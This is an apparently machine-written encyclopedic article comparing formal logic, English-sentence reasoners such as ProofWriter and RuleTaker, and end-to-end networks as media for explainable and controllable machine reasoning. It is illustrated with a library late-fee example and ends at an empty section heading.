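# Natural language versus formal logic as the medium of machine reasoning: what each gives in explanation and control

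## Three ways for a machine to reason, and what explaining and controlling mean

Machine reasoning is the branch of artificial intelligence concerned with programs that draw conclusions from facts and rules. Such a program usually needs a medium in which to hold what it knows and what it has worked out so far. For most of the field's history the medium was formal logic, an artificial language with exact rules for building sentences and for deriving one sentence from others. Since 2020 a line of research has used plain English instead, with a neural network (a program that learns its behaviour from examples) carrying out each step. Other systems keep no explicit statements, and the network goes straight from question to answer.

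The choice of medium affects how well people can understand why a reasoning program gave its answer, and how well they can change that answer by changing the facts or rules behind it. Advocates of English say it helps with both, since anyone can read a sentence and correct it. Critics reply that English is ambiguous, that the sentences shown may have little to do with how the network reached its answer, and that using English gives up formal guarantees.

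### One question in three forms

Suppose a library has two rules about late fees and a member called Rosa:

> Members who are students pay no late fees. Anyone enrolled at the college is a student. Rosa is a member and is enrolled. Does Rosa pay late fees?

The facts and rules together form the rule base. In first-order logic, the standard formal language for statements about things and their properties, the rule base looks like this:

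```
1.  ∀x ((Member(x) ∧ Student(x)) → ¬PaysLateFees(x))
2.  ∀x (Enrolled(x) → Student(x))
3.  Member(rosa)
4.  Enrolled(rosa)
```

The letter x stands for any person, and ∀x means "for every x". The sign ∧ means "and", → means "if … then", and ¬ means "it is not the case that". Words such as Member stand for properties, rosa stands for one person, and brackets group the parts that belong together. Formula 1 therefore reads "for every x, if x is a member and x is a student, then it is not the case that x pays late fees".

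A solver is a program that derives consequences from formulas by fixed rules. Here it substitutes rosa for x in formula 2 and gets "if Rosa is enrolled, Rosa is a student". With formula 4, that yields Student(rosa). The same substitution in formula 1, together with formula 3 and Student(rosa), yields ¬PaysLateFees(rosa). The solver uses only the form of the formulas, so replacing each property name with a nonsense word would not change the steps of the derivation.

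Logicians call the four formulas premises. Premises entail a conclusion if the conclusion must be true whenever they all are, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logical Consequence*. A step is valid when the statements it starts from entail the statement it ends with. "Anyone enrolled is a student; Rosa is a student; so Rosa is enrolled" is not a valid step, because someone could be a student without being enrolled. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* gives a less obvious case of the same mistake: all popes reside at the Vatican, John Paul II resides at the Vatican, so John Paul II is a pope. This step is invalid even though every sentence in it was true when John Paul II was pope.

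Two further terms describe whole procedures. A reasoning procedure is sound if it never derives a conclusion that its premises do not entail, and complete if it can derive every conclusion that they do entail. Either is cheap without the other: a procedure that derives nothing is sound, and one that derives every sentence is complete. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Classical Logic* (2000) proves both properties for a standard system of first-order logic. (Philosophers also call a single argument "sound" when it is valid and its premises are true. Soundness in a procedure carries no such promise about the premises.)

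An English-statement reasoner keeps the same material as sentences. Its record is a proof tree, which shows the statements that support each conclusion indented beneath it:

```
Rosa pays no late fees.
 ├─ Members who are students pay no late fees.        (rule)
 ├─ Rosa is a member.                                 (fact)
 └─ Rosa is a student.                                (intermediate conclusion)
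     ├─ Anyone enrolled at the college is a student.  (rule)
     └─ Rosa is enrolled at the college.              (fact)
```

A language model usually writes the reasoning steps. It is a neural network that acquires knowledge of language and the world by learning to predict the next word across a very large body of text (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026, *Large Language Models*). *ProofWriter* (Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark, 2020) is a clear example of such a reasoner. In its step-by-step version, the network reads the whole rule base and writes one new sentence that should follow by a single rule. The program adds that sentence to the rule base and reruns the network until it produces nothing new, then looks for the question or its negation among the results. The network has learned to write sentences that follow, but it can make mistakes, and no theorem guarantees that "Rosa is a student" follows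 from what it read.

In end-to-end prediction a network takes in the library's text and puts out "no". That one word is the whole record.

Real systems also mix these forms. Many language models write a chain of thought, which is free text before the answer. This text may look just like the tree above, but the answer need not depend on it. In a hybrid system, a language model translates the English into formulas and a solver does some or all of the reasoning.

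### From the advice taker to English rules

The idea of telling a machine what it should know, in statements, goes back to McCarthy (1959), in *Programs with Common Sense*. McCarthy proposed a program called the advice taker, which would deduce for itself the immediate consequences of whatever people told it. A report by McCarthy and Minsky at MIT describes it as a system for instructing a computer in declarative as well as imperative sentences, and the sentences were to be formulas of logic. The expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s put a version of this into practice with rules collected from specialists. One of the best known was MYCIN, which a Stanford group began in 1972 to advise physicians on infections. Its rules sat in the programming language LISP. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a chapter in the group's book of 1984, a command that displayed the current rule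 began as a debugging aid, and the group then saw that a physician could use it too if the rule appeared in English. An essay of 1973 by Gorry, a researcher at MIT, pushed them further. Gorry wanted programs to identify the steps and facts behind a deduction so that an expert "can correct one or more of them if necessary". MYCIN then gained the commands WHY and HOW, which Scott, Clancey and colleagues, in *Methods for Generating Explanations*, illustrate with a consultation. The program asks whether an infection began in hospital; the physician types WHY and sees the rule that needs the fact; the physician types HOW about an earlier finding and learns that it came from the physician's own entry. (Most of MYCIN's rules gave graded support, such as 0.8 for an organism's identity, and so fell short of entailment.)

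Expert systems proved brittle, and filling them with knowledge took a lot of work. Clark, Tafjord and Richardson (2020), in *Transformers as Soft Reasoners over Language*, tried to drop the formal language by training transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, to answer true-or-false questions about facts and rules written in English. They hoped that people could then inspect and correct the knowledge a network works with, which is close to what Gorry had asked for. Yang, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Logical Reasoning over Natural Language as Knowledge Representation*, surveyed the work that followed. They describe systems that reason over English statements as more interpretable than end-to-end networks, because they usually go step by step, and more controllable, because they follow a given knowledge base. The survey makes both claims in a single sentence, and they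 depend on what "interpretable" and "controllable" mean.

### What "explainable" runs together

When people call a system explainable, they may mean that its record is readable, that the steps in the record are valid, that the premises are true, or that the record produced the answer. These four properties are separate. In each case below, the library's system answers "no" about Rosa, and exactly one of the properties is missing.

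| Record behind the answer "no" | Readable to the desk clerk | Steps valid | Premises true | Produced the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A solver's derivation from formulas 1 to 4 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "Rosa is a member. Most members are students. So Rosa is a student and pays no late fees." | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| The English proof tree, from a college roll that still lists Rosa a month after she left | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
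| The English proof tree, from a network that answers "no" whenever the word "student" appears | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

No reasoning method removes the need for someone to check whether the college roll is current. *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (Lee and Hockenmaier, 2025) distinguishes the validity of a step from its groundedness, which is agreement with the information in the question. If a question gives 1955 as the year of Einstein's death and the system writes 1965, that step is ungrounded. If the earlier steps give only his birth in 1879 and his death at 76, writing 1965 is invalid. The tree about Rosa is valid and grounded, but it is still wrong about the world because the roll is out of date.

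A correct answer does not show that the reasoning behind it is valid. Lee and Hockenmaier cite ProcessBench, a 2024 benchmark in which up to 51.8 percent of correct answers to olympiad-level mathematics problems came with invalid reasoning.

The network that reacts to the word "student" is the hard case, because its record is word for word the same as an accurate one. Faithfulness is the degree to which the stated reasons are the ones that produced the answer. (Lee and Hockenmaier find that the word is more commonly used for text that is consistent with the question and the earlier steps.) Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that human judgments should play no part in measuring faithfulness, because they measure how convincing an explanation is, which the paper calls plausibility. They imagine a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant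 will reoffend, along with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. In that setting, an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst kind. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a November 2026 thesis, still calls faithfulness an open validation problem, because researchers cannot observe the decision process directly and their indirect tests give results that vary across tasks and models.

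Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) note in *Measuring AI Reasoning* that a faithful record, one that reflects what the model relied on, can still be incorrect, as with "most members are students" in the table. That record is arguably more useful to someone repairing the system than the flawless tree from the word-spotting network, because it shows where the fault is.

A system's design can partly determine whether its explanations are faithful to how it reached its answers. A solver's derivation is the computation itself. The step-by-step version of *ProofWriter* offers a proof only when it finds the question or its negation among the sentences it has already derived, and it answers "true" or "false" accordingly. In those cases the answer depends on the proof, so Tafjord and colleagues claim that the proofs represent the model's actual decisions. That seems right for the links between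 steps, but the proof doesn't show what happened inside each step. The network may cite the enrolment rule for "Rosa is a student" while responding to something else in the text. Jacovi and Goldberg warn against accepting that a design is interpretable because its builders say so. They expect never to see a perfectly faithful explanation, so they would rather ask how faithful an explanation is.

### Control, tested by an edit

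Controllability is how reliably editing a statement changes the answer as the edit implies and changes nothing else. Suppose the library's second rule becomes "Anyone enrolled full-time at the college is a student", and Rosa's entry becomes "Rosa is a member and is enrolled part-time". Then "Rosa is a student" no longer follows, and neither does "Rosa pays no late fees".

The premises do not entail that Rosa must pay, or that she need not. The rule base has no rule about members who are not students, and nothing in it establishes that Rosa is not a student, since full-time enrolment may be only one way of being one. The right answer is therefore "unknown". Tafjord and colleagues call this the open-world assumption. Under the closed-world assumption, which Clark and colleagues used, any statement that does not follow from the rule base counts as false. Nothing proves that Rosa pays late fees,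 so the answer stays "no" even though the reason for it has gone. If the library had written "are exempt from late fees" and asked whether Rosa is exempt, the answer would again be "no", and the clerk would charge her.

So graders have to settle the convention before scoring a system on an edit. The open-world reading fits the library's wording better. It also makes a better test, because the word-spotting network from the table would still answer "no" after the edit, and that answer would count as correct under the closed-world reading.

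The other half of the definition is that the edit should not change other people's answers. Omar, another member, is enrolled full-time, so his answer should stay "no". In the logical version, an editor can easily break this by changing formula 2 to require EnrolledFullTime while leaving Omar's entry as Enrolled(omar). The solver follows the formulas exactly, so it can no longer derive that Omar is a student. An English-statement reasoner can fail because of what its network learned in training. People commonly call part-timers students, so the network may keep writing "Rosa is a student" despite the new rule. With end-to-end prediction, the library can edit the input text but can judge the effect only by the final answer.

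### Where the positions part

Supporters of formal logic, English statements, end-to-end prediction and hybrid systems could all accept these definitions. They disagree on five questions, most of which can be tested experimentally.

1. Does the answer depend on the stated reasons? If a system would still answer "no" after someone deleted "Rosa is a student" from its record, the tree is decoration.
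2. Does editing a sentence change the answer as it should, for Rosa and for Omar?
3. How much damage do ambiguity in English and errors in translation to logic do? "Enrolled" could mean enrolled this term or enrolled at any time, and a solver with the wrong formula will give a perfect proof about a rule the library never made.
4. How much certainty is lost without formal proof? An occasional invalid step may be tolerable in a dispute over a library fine and intolerable in software that controls an aircraft.
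5. Can people find the errors in what they read? The English tree is an advantage over the formulas only if the clerk who reads it notices that Rosa left the college a month ago.

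## The case for formal logic

Defenders of formal logic want every statement in a rule base to have one fixed meaning and every conclusion to come with a derivation that others can check. Delgrande, Glimm and colleagues (2023) set out the argument in *Current and Future Challenges in Knowledge Representation and Reasoning*, after a workshop of specialists in July 2022. Once a semantics defines what the formulas mean, researchers can prove that an inference procedure is sound and complete for it. The rule base describes its subject but doesn't prescribe how a program should use the information, so people can add facts or correct errors without changing the inference procedure. The system can also justify what it did, for example by showing that it withheld an effective drug because the patient is allergic to the drug's class. In *On the relevance of logic for AI*, Belle finds much the same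 advantages in McCarthy's original proposal, which would let outsiders scrutinise the program's knowledge and improve its behaviour by making statements to it.

Delgrande and colleagues also discuss Brian Smith's hypothesis that any intelligent system must contain structures that outsiders can read as statements of its knowledge, and that these structures must help cause its behaviour. They leave open whether all intelligent systems fit this description, though a solver certainly does.

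### A derivation that anyone can check

First-order logic defines entailment in terms of interpretations. For the library, an interpretation is a group of people, a choice of which one is rosa, and, for each property, a list of who has it. Formula 2 is true in an interpretation if everyone on the Enrolled list is also on the Student list. The premises entail the conclusion if the conclusion is true in every interpretation that makes all the premises true.

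Many solvers use a method called resolution. It first rewrites each formula as a clause, a set of alternatives joined by ∨ ("or"), so that "if enrolled, then a student" becomes "not enrolled, or a student". To show that Rosa pays no late fees, the solver assumes that she does pay them and looks for a contradiction:

```
1.  ¬Member(x) ∨ ¬Student(x) ∨ ¬PaysLateFees(x)     rule
2.  ¬Enrolled(x) ∨ Student(x)                       rule
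3.  Member(rosa)                                    fact
4.  Enrolled(rosa)                                  fact
5.  PaysLateFees(rosa)                              assumption
6.  ¬Member(rosa) ∨ ¬Student(rosa)                  from 1 and 5
7.  ¬Student(rosa)                                  from 3 and 6
8.  ¬Enrolled(rosa)                                 from 2 and 7
9.  contradiction                                   from 4 and 8
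```

From line 6 on, the solver derives each line from two earlier ones, one of which contains a statement that the other denies. It removes the statement and its denial and combines the rest. Line 6 follows because clause 1 gives three alternatives for Rosa and line 5 rules out the third, so one of the first two must be true. A person can check every line this way without knowing anything about libraries.

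A program can check a formal proof, and the checker can be much simpler than the solver that found the proof. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) describes a checker for its own proof notation that takes a few pages of code. People can audit that code, and it behaves the same way on every run. A language model acting as judge has billions of parameters, and its verdict may change with the wording of the prompt or the version of the model.

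Solvers can also justify the answer "unknown" by finding two interpretations that make all the premises true but give different answers. After the edit that left Rosa enrolled part-time, for example, there is one interpretation in which she is a member, is not a student and pays late fees, and another in which she pays none. Together they prove that the rule base does not settle the question. When a reasoner that works with English statements answers "unknown", it has only failed to find a proof.

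An editor can also use the solver to preview a change by running every member's question against the old and new rule bases and listing the answers that differ.

### Rules with exceptions

Classical logic, including first-order logic, is monotonic, meaning that adding a premise never removes a conclusion. An extra premise can only rule out interpretations, and a conclusion that was true in all of them is still true in those that remain. An editor can therefore enter Omar's record without removing Rosa's exemption. Deleting a premise is also fairly safe, because a conclusion still follows if at least one derivation of it doesn't use that premise.

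Exceptions are where this becomes awkward. Suppose the library decides that students who have lost a book do pay late fees, and Rosa has lost one:

```
E1.  ∀x ((Student(x) ∧ LostBook(x)) → PaysLateFees(x))
E2.  LostBook(rosa)
```

The solver can now derive that Rosa pays late fees, and it can still derive that she doesn't. No interpretation makes all six formulas true, so by the definition of entailment they entail every statement, including that Omar pays late fees and that he doesn't. One careless addition has made the solver's answers about everyone useless. To fix this, the editor has to change formula 1 to exclude people who have lost a book, and then record that Omar has not lost one, because otherwise his exemption no longer follows.

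In non-monotonic logics, several of which Delgrande and colleagues describe, a system can withdraw old conclusions when it gets new information. Default logic adds rules that apply only if their result is consistent with everything else the system holds, so the library could write "student members pay no late fees, unless something implies that they do". If E1 and E2 are in the rule base, they block this default for Rosa, but it still applies to Omar. Circumscription makes the set of exceptional cases as small as the facts allow. The closed-world assumption is also non-monotonic, because Omar counts as not having lost a book only until someone records a loss.

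This is closer to what McCarthy wanted, since the editor can correct the system just by telling it something. But a new fact may now change earlier answers, so the editor has to rerun the questions to check. Defaults can also conflict. If a second default is that staff normally pay late fees, and Omar is both a student and a staff member, default logic allows one set of conclusions in which he pays and another in which he doesn't. Someone has to decide which default takes priority. Delgrande and colleagues say that ensuring the correct inferences remains a challenge, and that arguably nobody knows how to fully represent even "birds normally fly" together with "penguins normally do not fly".

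### What formal logic costs

The best-known drawback of formal logic is the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck, the labour of turning what people know into formulas. Belle illustrates how much must be written down, using the example of a program that can paint a box and push it. People would assume that a blue box is still blue after a push, but in classical logic the program needs a statement of this, and others for everything else that a push leaves unchanged. It also needs statements that a push works only if the pusher is strong enough, has free hands, and is subject to normal gravity. Delgrande and colleagues report substantial progress in some areas, such as description logics, which are restricted languages for defining categories, but elsewhere the difficulty still holds back practical systems. Language models can now draft many of the formulas, though they make translation errors.

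Systems built this way tend to be brittle. If someone forgets to enter formula 3, the solver answers "unknown", whereas a clerk who sees Rosa's borrower's card will still treat her as a member. *Learning Symbolic Rules for Reasoning in Quasi-Natural Language* (Yang and Deng, 2021) attributes the limited success and brittleness of rule-based systems to writing the rules by hand.

Synonyms cause similar trouble. If the college's file has Registered(rosa) where the library's rule has Enrolled, the solver treats the two predicates as unrelated. Arkoudas and Batzoglou give the example of "Tom is thin", from which any English speaker can conclude that Tom is not overweight. The conclusion depends on what the words mean, so a solver cannot reach it until someone adds a formula connecting "thin" and "overweight". Arkoudas and Batzoglou also recall that researchers tried logic in the early contests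 on textual entailment, which began in 2005 and required systems to judge whether one short text follows from another. The results were underwhelming, and statistical methods with much shallower representations replaced logic.

Making a logical language more expressive can also weaken the guarantees a solver provides. No procedure can decide, for every set of first-order formulas, whether a given conclusion follows. A complete solver will find a proof if there is one, given enough time and memory, but it may run forever if there isn't. Designers therefore often restrict the language. Horn clauses, for instance, contain at most one alternative without a negation sign. The library's rules fit this pattern, but "members who are neither students nor staff pay late fees" does not. Even a decidable problem may take too long to solve. Delgrande and colleagues acknowledge that practical procedures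 sometimes give up soundness or completeness for speed, which removes the guarantee that was the reason for choosing logic.

Defenders reply that critics often have only classical true-or-false logic in mind. Belle points to fuzzy logic, where statements have degrees of truth. If one statement is true to degree 0.6 and another to degree 0.4, their conjunction is true to degree 0.4. Other systems attach probabilities to formulas or reason about real numbers. McCarthy worried that people seldom have the numbers such systems need, and Belle agrees that a program should be able to represent "Rosa is a student or on the staff" without assigning a probability to either. Belle also argues that no other technique has been shown to solve the problem of exceptions. Belle wrote this when GPT-4 was OpenAI's newest model. The argument is less persuasive now that language models handle everyday exceptions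 much of the time, although they have no definition of which conclusions should be withdrawn.

These replies seem to answer the complaint that logic is too rigid to describe an uncertain world. They do less to ease the bottleneck, since somebody must also supply the degrees or probabilities.

### Keeping the guarantee in something like English

Controlled English is the most direct attempt to have both. It restricts the grammar and vocabulary, ideally so far that each sentence has one reading and software can turn it into a formula. *Specifying Logic Programs in Controlled Natural Language* presents it as a way out for people caught between the over-flexibility of ordinary language and formal notation that untrained users can't follow. The library might write:

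> No member who is a student pays a late fee. Everyone who is enrolled is a student. Rosa is a member. Rosa is enrolled.

Kuhn (2015), in *A Survey and Classification of Controlled Natural Languages*, lists 100 such languages based on English and grades their precision from 1 (ordinary English) to 5 (formal logic). Attempto Controlled English, which dates from 1996, gets a 4. Software maps its sentences to a variant of first-order logic, but many deductions, such as those involving plurals, need background axioms that the language does not specify. E2V gets a 5. It accepts sentences like "Every artist who employs a carpenter despises every beekeeper who admires him" and corresponds to a part of first-order logic with only two variables. A solver can therefore always decide whether a text is consistent, though the worst case takes at least exponential time.

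Controlled English makes formal statements easier to read, but someone must still write down every fact and connect every synonym. In mathematics, it has also lagged behind plain formal notation. *A Survey of Languages for Formalizing Mathematics* found in 2020 that the largest formal systems had libraries of up to about 100,000 theorems, while no controlled language had a substantial library.

Natural logic draws inferences without formulas, by replacing words in ordinary sentences. MacCartney and Manning (2007), in *Natural Logic for Textual Inference*, were the first to apply a computational version to textual entailment. It relies on another kind of monotonicity, a property of positions in a sentence that determines whether a word there may be replaced by a more general or a more specific one. As *Can recursive neural tensor networks learn logical reasoning?* (2013) explains, "some" allows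 more general words in both of its positions, and "no" allows more specific words in both. "All" allows more specific words in the first position and more general words in the second. "Most" allows more general words in the second position and neither kind of replacement in the first.

The system compares a premise with a hypothesis like this:

```
Premise:     No student pays a late fee.
Hypothesis:  No undergraduate pays a late fee.

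Align:       student / undergraduate
Relate:      "student" is the more general word         ⊐
Project:     "no" reverses the direction                ⊐ becomes ⊏
Result:      the premise entails the hypothesis         ⊏
```

If "some" replaces "no", nothing reverses the direction, so the premise does not entail the hypothesis. Negating the sentence with "no" reverses the direction again, as *HELP* (2019) notes, so "it is not true that no student pays a late fee" entails "it is not true that no person pays a late fee". The later version of the system uses seven relations between words or phrases, including equivalence, the two directions above, and exclusion, as between "full-time" and "part-time". According to *Exploring End-to-End Differentiable Natural Logic Modeling* (2020), MacCartney and Manning arrived at the seven by examining sixteen possible relations between sets and discarding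 nine degenerate ones.

Natural logic handles synonyms well because it can treat "registered" and "enrolled" as equivalent. However, Yang and Deng observe that its predefined rules restrict it to monotonicity reasoning. It edits one sentence into another, so it has no obvious way to merge "Rosa is a member" with "Rosa is a student", which the library's first rule requires. Its results are also only as reliable as the alignment and the word relations. *Neuro-symbolic Natural Logic with Introspective Revision for Natural Language Inference* (2022) keeps the seven relations and the projection step inside a partly neural system, where learned judgments can be wrong.

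Episodic Logic, which Lenhart Schubert and Chung Hee Hwang began developing in the late 1980s, extends logic to make it more like English. Its formulas follow the phrases of an English sentence quite closely, with direct counterparts for words such as "most" and "very". It is named for its treatment of events. In "Rosa returned the book late, which annoyed the librarian", the word "which" refers to the late return. Episodic Logic gives that episode a name, so another formula can state that it caused the annoyance. An inference program called EPILOG reasons with these formulas. The closeness to English makes translation more direct, but a person or a program still has to do it, and because Episodic Logic is at least as expressive as first-order logic, it is undecidable too.

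Yang and Deng keep the sentences and learn the rules from examples. In their system, MetaQNL, a rule is a pattern of words with variables, and a prover applies it by filling the variables in:

```
[A] is enrolled at the college   ⊢   [A] is a student
```

The sign ⊢ separates a rule's premise from its conclusion. The system learns such rules by proposing specific ones for each training example, generalising them by replacing the parts that differ with variables, and using a solver to choose a small set that accounts for the examples. On RuleTaker, Clark and colleagues' test of English facts and rules, the learned rules totalled 2,869 symbols and were competitive with a neural network of 11 billion parameters. However, RuleTaker's sentences come from templates, and Arkoudas and Batzoglou now rate the test as highly saturated.

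A program can check every MetaQNL proof against the learned rules, but this is a weaker guarantee than soundness because the rules themselves may be wrong. MetaQNL treats words as bare symbols and lets a variable stand for any string of them. If [A] is "Nobody", the rule above leads from "Nobody is enrolled at the college" to "Nobody is a student", which does not follow, since there may be students elsewhere. This cannot happen in first-order logic because "nobody" is not a name and no variable can take it as a value.

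### Whether controlled English is a formal language in disguise

Arkoudas and Batzoglou ask language models to write proofs. They considered letting the models use controlled English but decided against it because, for practical purposes, any such language "is itself a formal language". It needs a fixed grammar, a vocabulary and rules for what each pronoun refers to, and they expect that specifying these would be orders of magnitude harder than specifying their own notation. They add that models might not keep to it. A stray clause or a change of tense could make a sentence unreadable to the software, and such slips would be harder to repair than slips in formal notation.

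The first claim is too strong if it covers every controlled English. Kuhn gives Basic English and the aerospace industry's Simplified Technical English a precision of 2, which means that software cannot interpret them reliably, but those languages also offer no formal guarantee. For the languages that do, the claim looks right, and it fits *Attempto*'s description of controlled language as a "view of a logic language".

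How much work a controlled English takes depends on how much it must express. E2V needs 15 grammar rules and nine rules for common words, and Kuhn estimates that a full description would take no more than ten pages, which puts it in the same class as first-order logic. But E2V is a language for stating facts, and a proof must also show where an assumption starts and stops applying. A controlled English that can do this might well take as much work as Arkoudas and Batzoglou expect.

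Whether writers keep to a controlled language seems to depend on the help they get. Caterpillar introduced a simplified English for its service manuals in 1971 and dropped it in 1982, partly because it could not enforce the guidelines. *Specifying Logic Programs in Controlled Natural Language* cites studies from the 1980s in which users seemed able to stay within the limits, particularly when the system paraphrased their sentences back to them. Kuhn describes an editor, Drafter-II, that makes straying impossible because users build each sentence from the options it offers. Software can restrict a language model in much the same way, by blocking any next word that the grammar does not allow. Arkoudas and Batzoglou tested models on their own notation, not controlled English, and found that stronger models made far fewer syntax errors. The worry that models will stray is therefore reasonable,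 but keeping them within the language is probably the easier part of the problem.

A sentence that breaks the grammar produces an error message, but *Trustworthy Formal Natural Language Specifications* (2023) warns that the natural and formal readings of a text can also "silently diverge". In one controlled language for business rules that Kuhn describes, "or" allows both options unless the writer adds "but not both". If a clerk writes "a student may borrow a laptop or a camera", meaning only one of the two, the rule is grammatical but lets students take both.

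## The case for reasoning over English sentences

Controlled English keeps the guarantees of logic by limiting what people may write. Since 2020, other researchers have given up those guarantees to let people write ordinary English, with a neural network replacing the solver. The survey by Yang and colleagues presents the case for this approach.

The paper lists five problems with formal languages: brittleness, the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck, difficulty with synonyms, solvers' inability to process raw text, and their sensitivity to errors in labelled data. According to the paper, a language model eases all five. The model has absorbed much knowledge from text, so it may still answer well when the rule base lacks a fact or contains an error. It recognises that "registered" and "enrolled" are close in meaning. And since the rules are in English, software could collect many of them from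 the web. Most of these claims concern what such systems could do.

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Natural Language Reasoning, A Survey*, add that English is a more natural way for people to interact with a computer, which is hard to dispute. They also say that it allows defeasible (non-monotonic) reasoning and that formal methods are incapable of it. The claim about formal methods is too strong, since default logic and circumscription are formal methods for this kind of reasoning.

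### What the argument needs

Yang and colleagues compare these systems with end-to-end networks in a single sentence, on interpretability, controllability and catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new material overwrites what a network learned earlier. They base the comparison on the systems' reasoning steps and the knowledge base the systems are given. An explicit knowledge base is supposed to reduce forgetting.

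These reasons are too short to carry their conclusions. Spelled out, the argument for interpretability seems to need five premises:

1. The system holds its facts, rules and intermediate conclusions as English sentences.
2. It reaches its answer in steps, each of which turns a few of those sentences into a new one.
3. A step draws on nothing except the sentences it cites.
4. The answer comes from the last of these sentences, and the network has no other route to it.
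5. People can read a step and tell whether it follows.

If all five premises hold, anyone who reads the record knows why the system gave its answer. The argument for controllability also requires that when someone edits a sentence, the steps that use it change as the new wording requires and the other steps stay the same. The argument about forgetting requires only that new knowledge is added to the rule base without retraining the network.

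The survey states only the first two premises. The claim about forgetting is the safest of the three, because the library can add a rule without changing the network. But this advantage has little to do with reasoning in steps, since a network that reads the rule base and answers "no" without intermediate steps has it too.

The third premise conflicts with the survey's proposed remedy for brittleness. The built-in knowledge that lets a network fill in Rosa's missing membership may also lead it to keep counting part-timers as students after the library has ruled that they are not. One possible solution is to have the network write down whatever it adds as sentences that people can see and delete.

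The systems of 2020 to 2022 make most sense as attempts to secure the third and fourth premises.

### RuleTaker: English rules, one-word answers

RuleTaker, by Clark and colleagues, was the first of these systems. It takes an English rule base and a statement and outputs "true" or "false" with no steps in between, so it is end-to-end prediction.

Its training data came from a program that generated small random rule bases in logic, with 1 to 16 facts and 1 to 9 rules, worked out everything that followed from them, and used templates to turn the formulas into English. A typical fact is "Bob is big" and a typical rule is "Big people are rough". Because the content is arbitrary, knowledge of the world doesn't help. The five datasets had 100,000 questions each and differed in the longest chain of rules a question could require, from none to five.

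The network was right about 99 percent of the time on new rule bases with chains no longer than those in training. It could also handle longer chains if the training chains were long enough. A network trained on chains of up to three rules scored 97.6 percent on chains of five, and Clark and colleagues summarise such results as "95%+". A network trained on chains of up to two rules scored 37.2 percent on chains of five.

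People don't usually write in template English, so Clark and colleagues also paid crowdworkers to rephrase the facts and rules. "Alan is blue" could become "Alan often feels rather blue." Their best network scored 66.6 percent on these versions without further training, while a network trained on other paraphrases scored 98.8 percent. On hand-written rule bases, the network trained on the longest chains of inference solved two versions of a puzzle about birds almost perfectly but scored 76.7 percent on the largest of four rule bases about electrical circuits.

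Clark and colleagues leave open whether the network is reasoning or only imitating the results of reasoning, but they did test whether its answers depend on the right sentences. They took rule bases from which a statement followed and deleted one sentence at a time. The network kept its answer more than 99 percent of the time when the proof did not need the deleted sentence. When the proof did need it, the network correctly changed its answer to "false" in 81 percent of cases and wrongly kept it in the rest. Later researchers found ways to fool such networks.

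### ProofWriter: why one step at a time works better

Besides the step-by-step version described earlier, ProofWriter has a version that writes the answer and the entire proof in one output. Tafjord and colleagues trained both versions on questions that needed at most three steps, then compared them on longer proofs. The table gives the percentage of questions for which each version's proof was completely right, under the closed-world assumption.

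| Steps needed | Whole proof at once | One step at a time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.7 | 95.4 |
| 3 | 93.4 | 90.4 |
| 4 | 69.9 | 88.9 |
| 5 | 27.4 | 87.8 |

The all-at-once network does slightly better than the step-by-step network on proof lengths it saw in training, but much worse on longer proofs. A five-step proof requires a longer and more deeply nested output than any it has produced before. The format probably makes this harder, because the network must write the last rule of the proof before the conclusions that rule relies on. The step-by-step network only has to repeat the single step it was trained on. Its errors still accumulate, but single steps are reliable enough that the total error stays small. Training the all-at-once network on longer proofs also removes most of its weakness, raising its score on five-step proofs to 89.3 percent.

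The second difference, which matters more for explanation, is whether the network confirms the steps in its own proofs. Tafjord and colleagues took the all-at-once network's proofs and gave each step back to the same network as a separate question. After training on three steps, only 13.8 percent of its five-step proofs were both correct and confirmed. About half of its correct proofs therefore contained at least one step that the network did not confirm. A proof from the step-by-step version cannot fail this test, because it consists of steps that the network actually took.

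When a statement does not follow, a version of ProofWriter can also list each fact that would make it follow if added alone. If nobody has entered Rosa as a member, it should propose "Rosa is a member" as the fact the exemption needs, and leave a person to decide whether it is true. On template English the list was exactly right about 94 percent of the time, though this fell to 62 percent on one of the circuit rule bases. A solver could find the same missing fact by trial and error. Still, this method deals with brittleness without letting the network add the fact unseen.

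The step-by-step version is reliable, but it draws conclusions whether or not they help answer the question. In a library with thousands of members, it would work out everybody's student status before it answered about Rosa. Every conclusion also lengthens the text that the network must read, and ProofWriter's network read only 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) by default.

### Proofs that people wrote

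All of these proofs came from random rule bases. *Explaining Answers with Entailment Trees* (Dalvi, Jansen and colleagues, 2021) introduced EntailmentBank, a collection of proofs about the real world. Three trained students wrote proof trees for 1,840 school science questions, spending about 20 minutes on each. A tree starts from general facts, such as that a mirror is a kind of reflective object, and ends with a statement that combines the question with its correct answer. The students were asked to include everything a young child would need to be told. A step counted as good if its conclusion was something "a person would typically infer", a looser standard than logical entailment.

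Dalvi and colleagues then trained a network, EntailmentWriter, to write such trees in one output. When it received only the sentences a tree needed, 35.3 percent of its trees matched the students' exactly. This fell to 25.6 percent when irrelevant sentences were mixed in, up to a total of 30, and to 2.9 percent when the system had to find the sentences in the full collection of facts. Exact matching is a strict test, since one set of facts can support several good trees. When people judged 50 of the trees from the easiest setting, they accepted 58 percent.

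Dalvi and colleagues examined 100 steps from imperfect trees and found that the faults were often in the logic. Thirty of the steps were correct. Among the incorrect ones, 47 percent had conclusions that did not follow from their premises and 41 percent merely repeated a premise. One tree was meant to explain why a person cannot see somebody in a dark room. Given that one person is in the dark room and another is looking in, the network generated the conclusion that the second could see the first.

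EntailmentWriter also receives the correct answer as part of its input. Its tree can justify the answer but can't be its source, so the fourth premise doesn't hold.

### Checking each step

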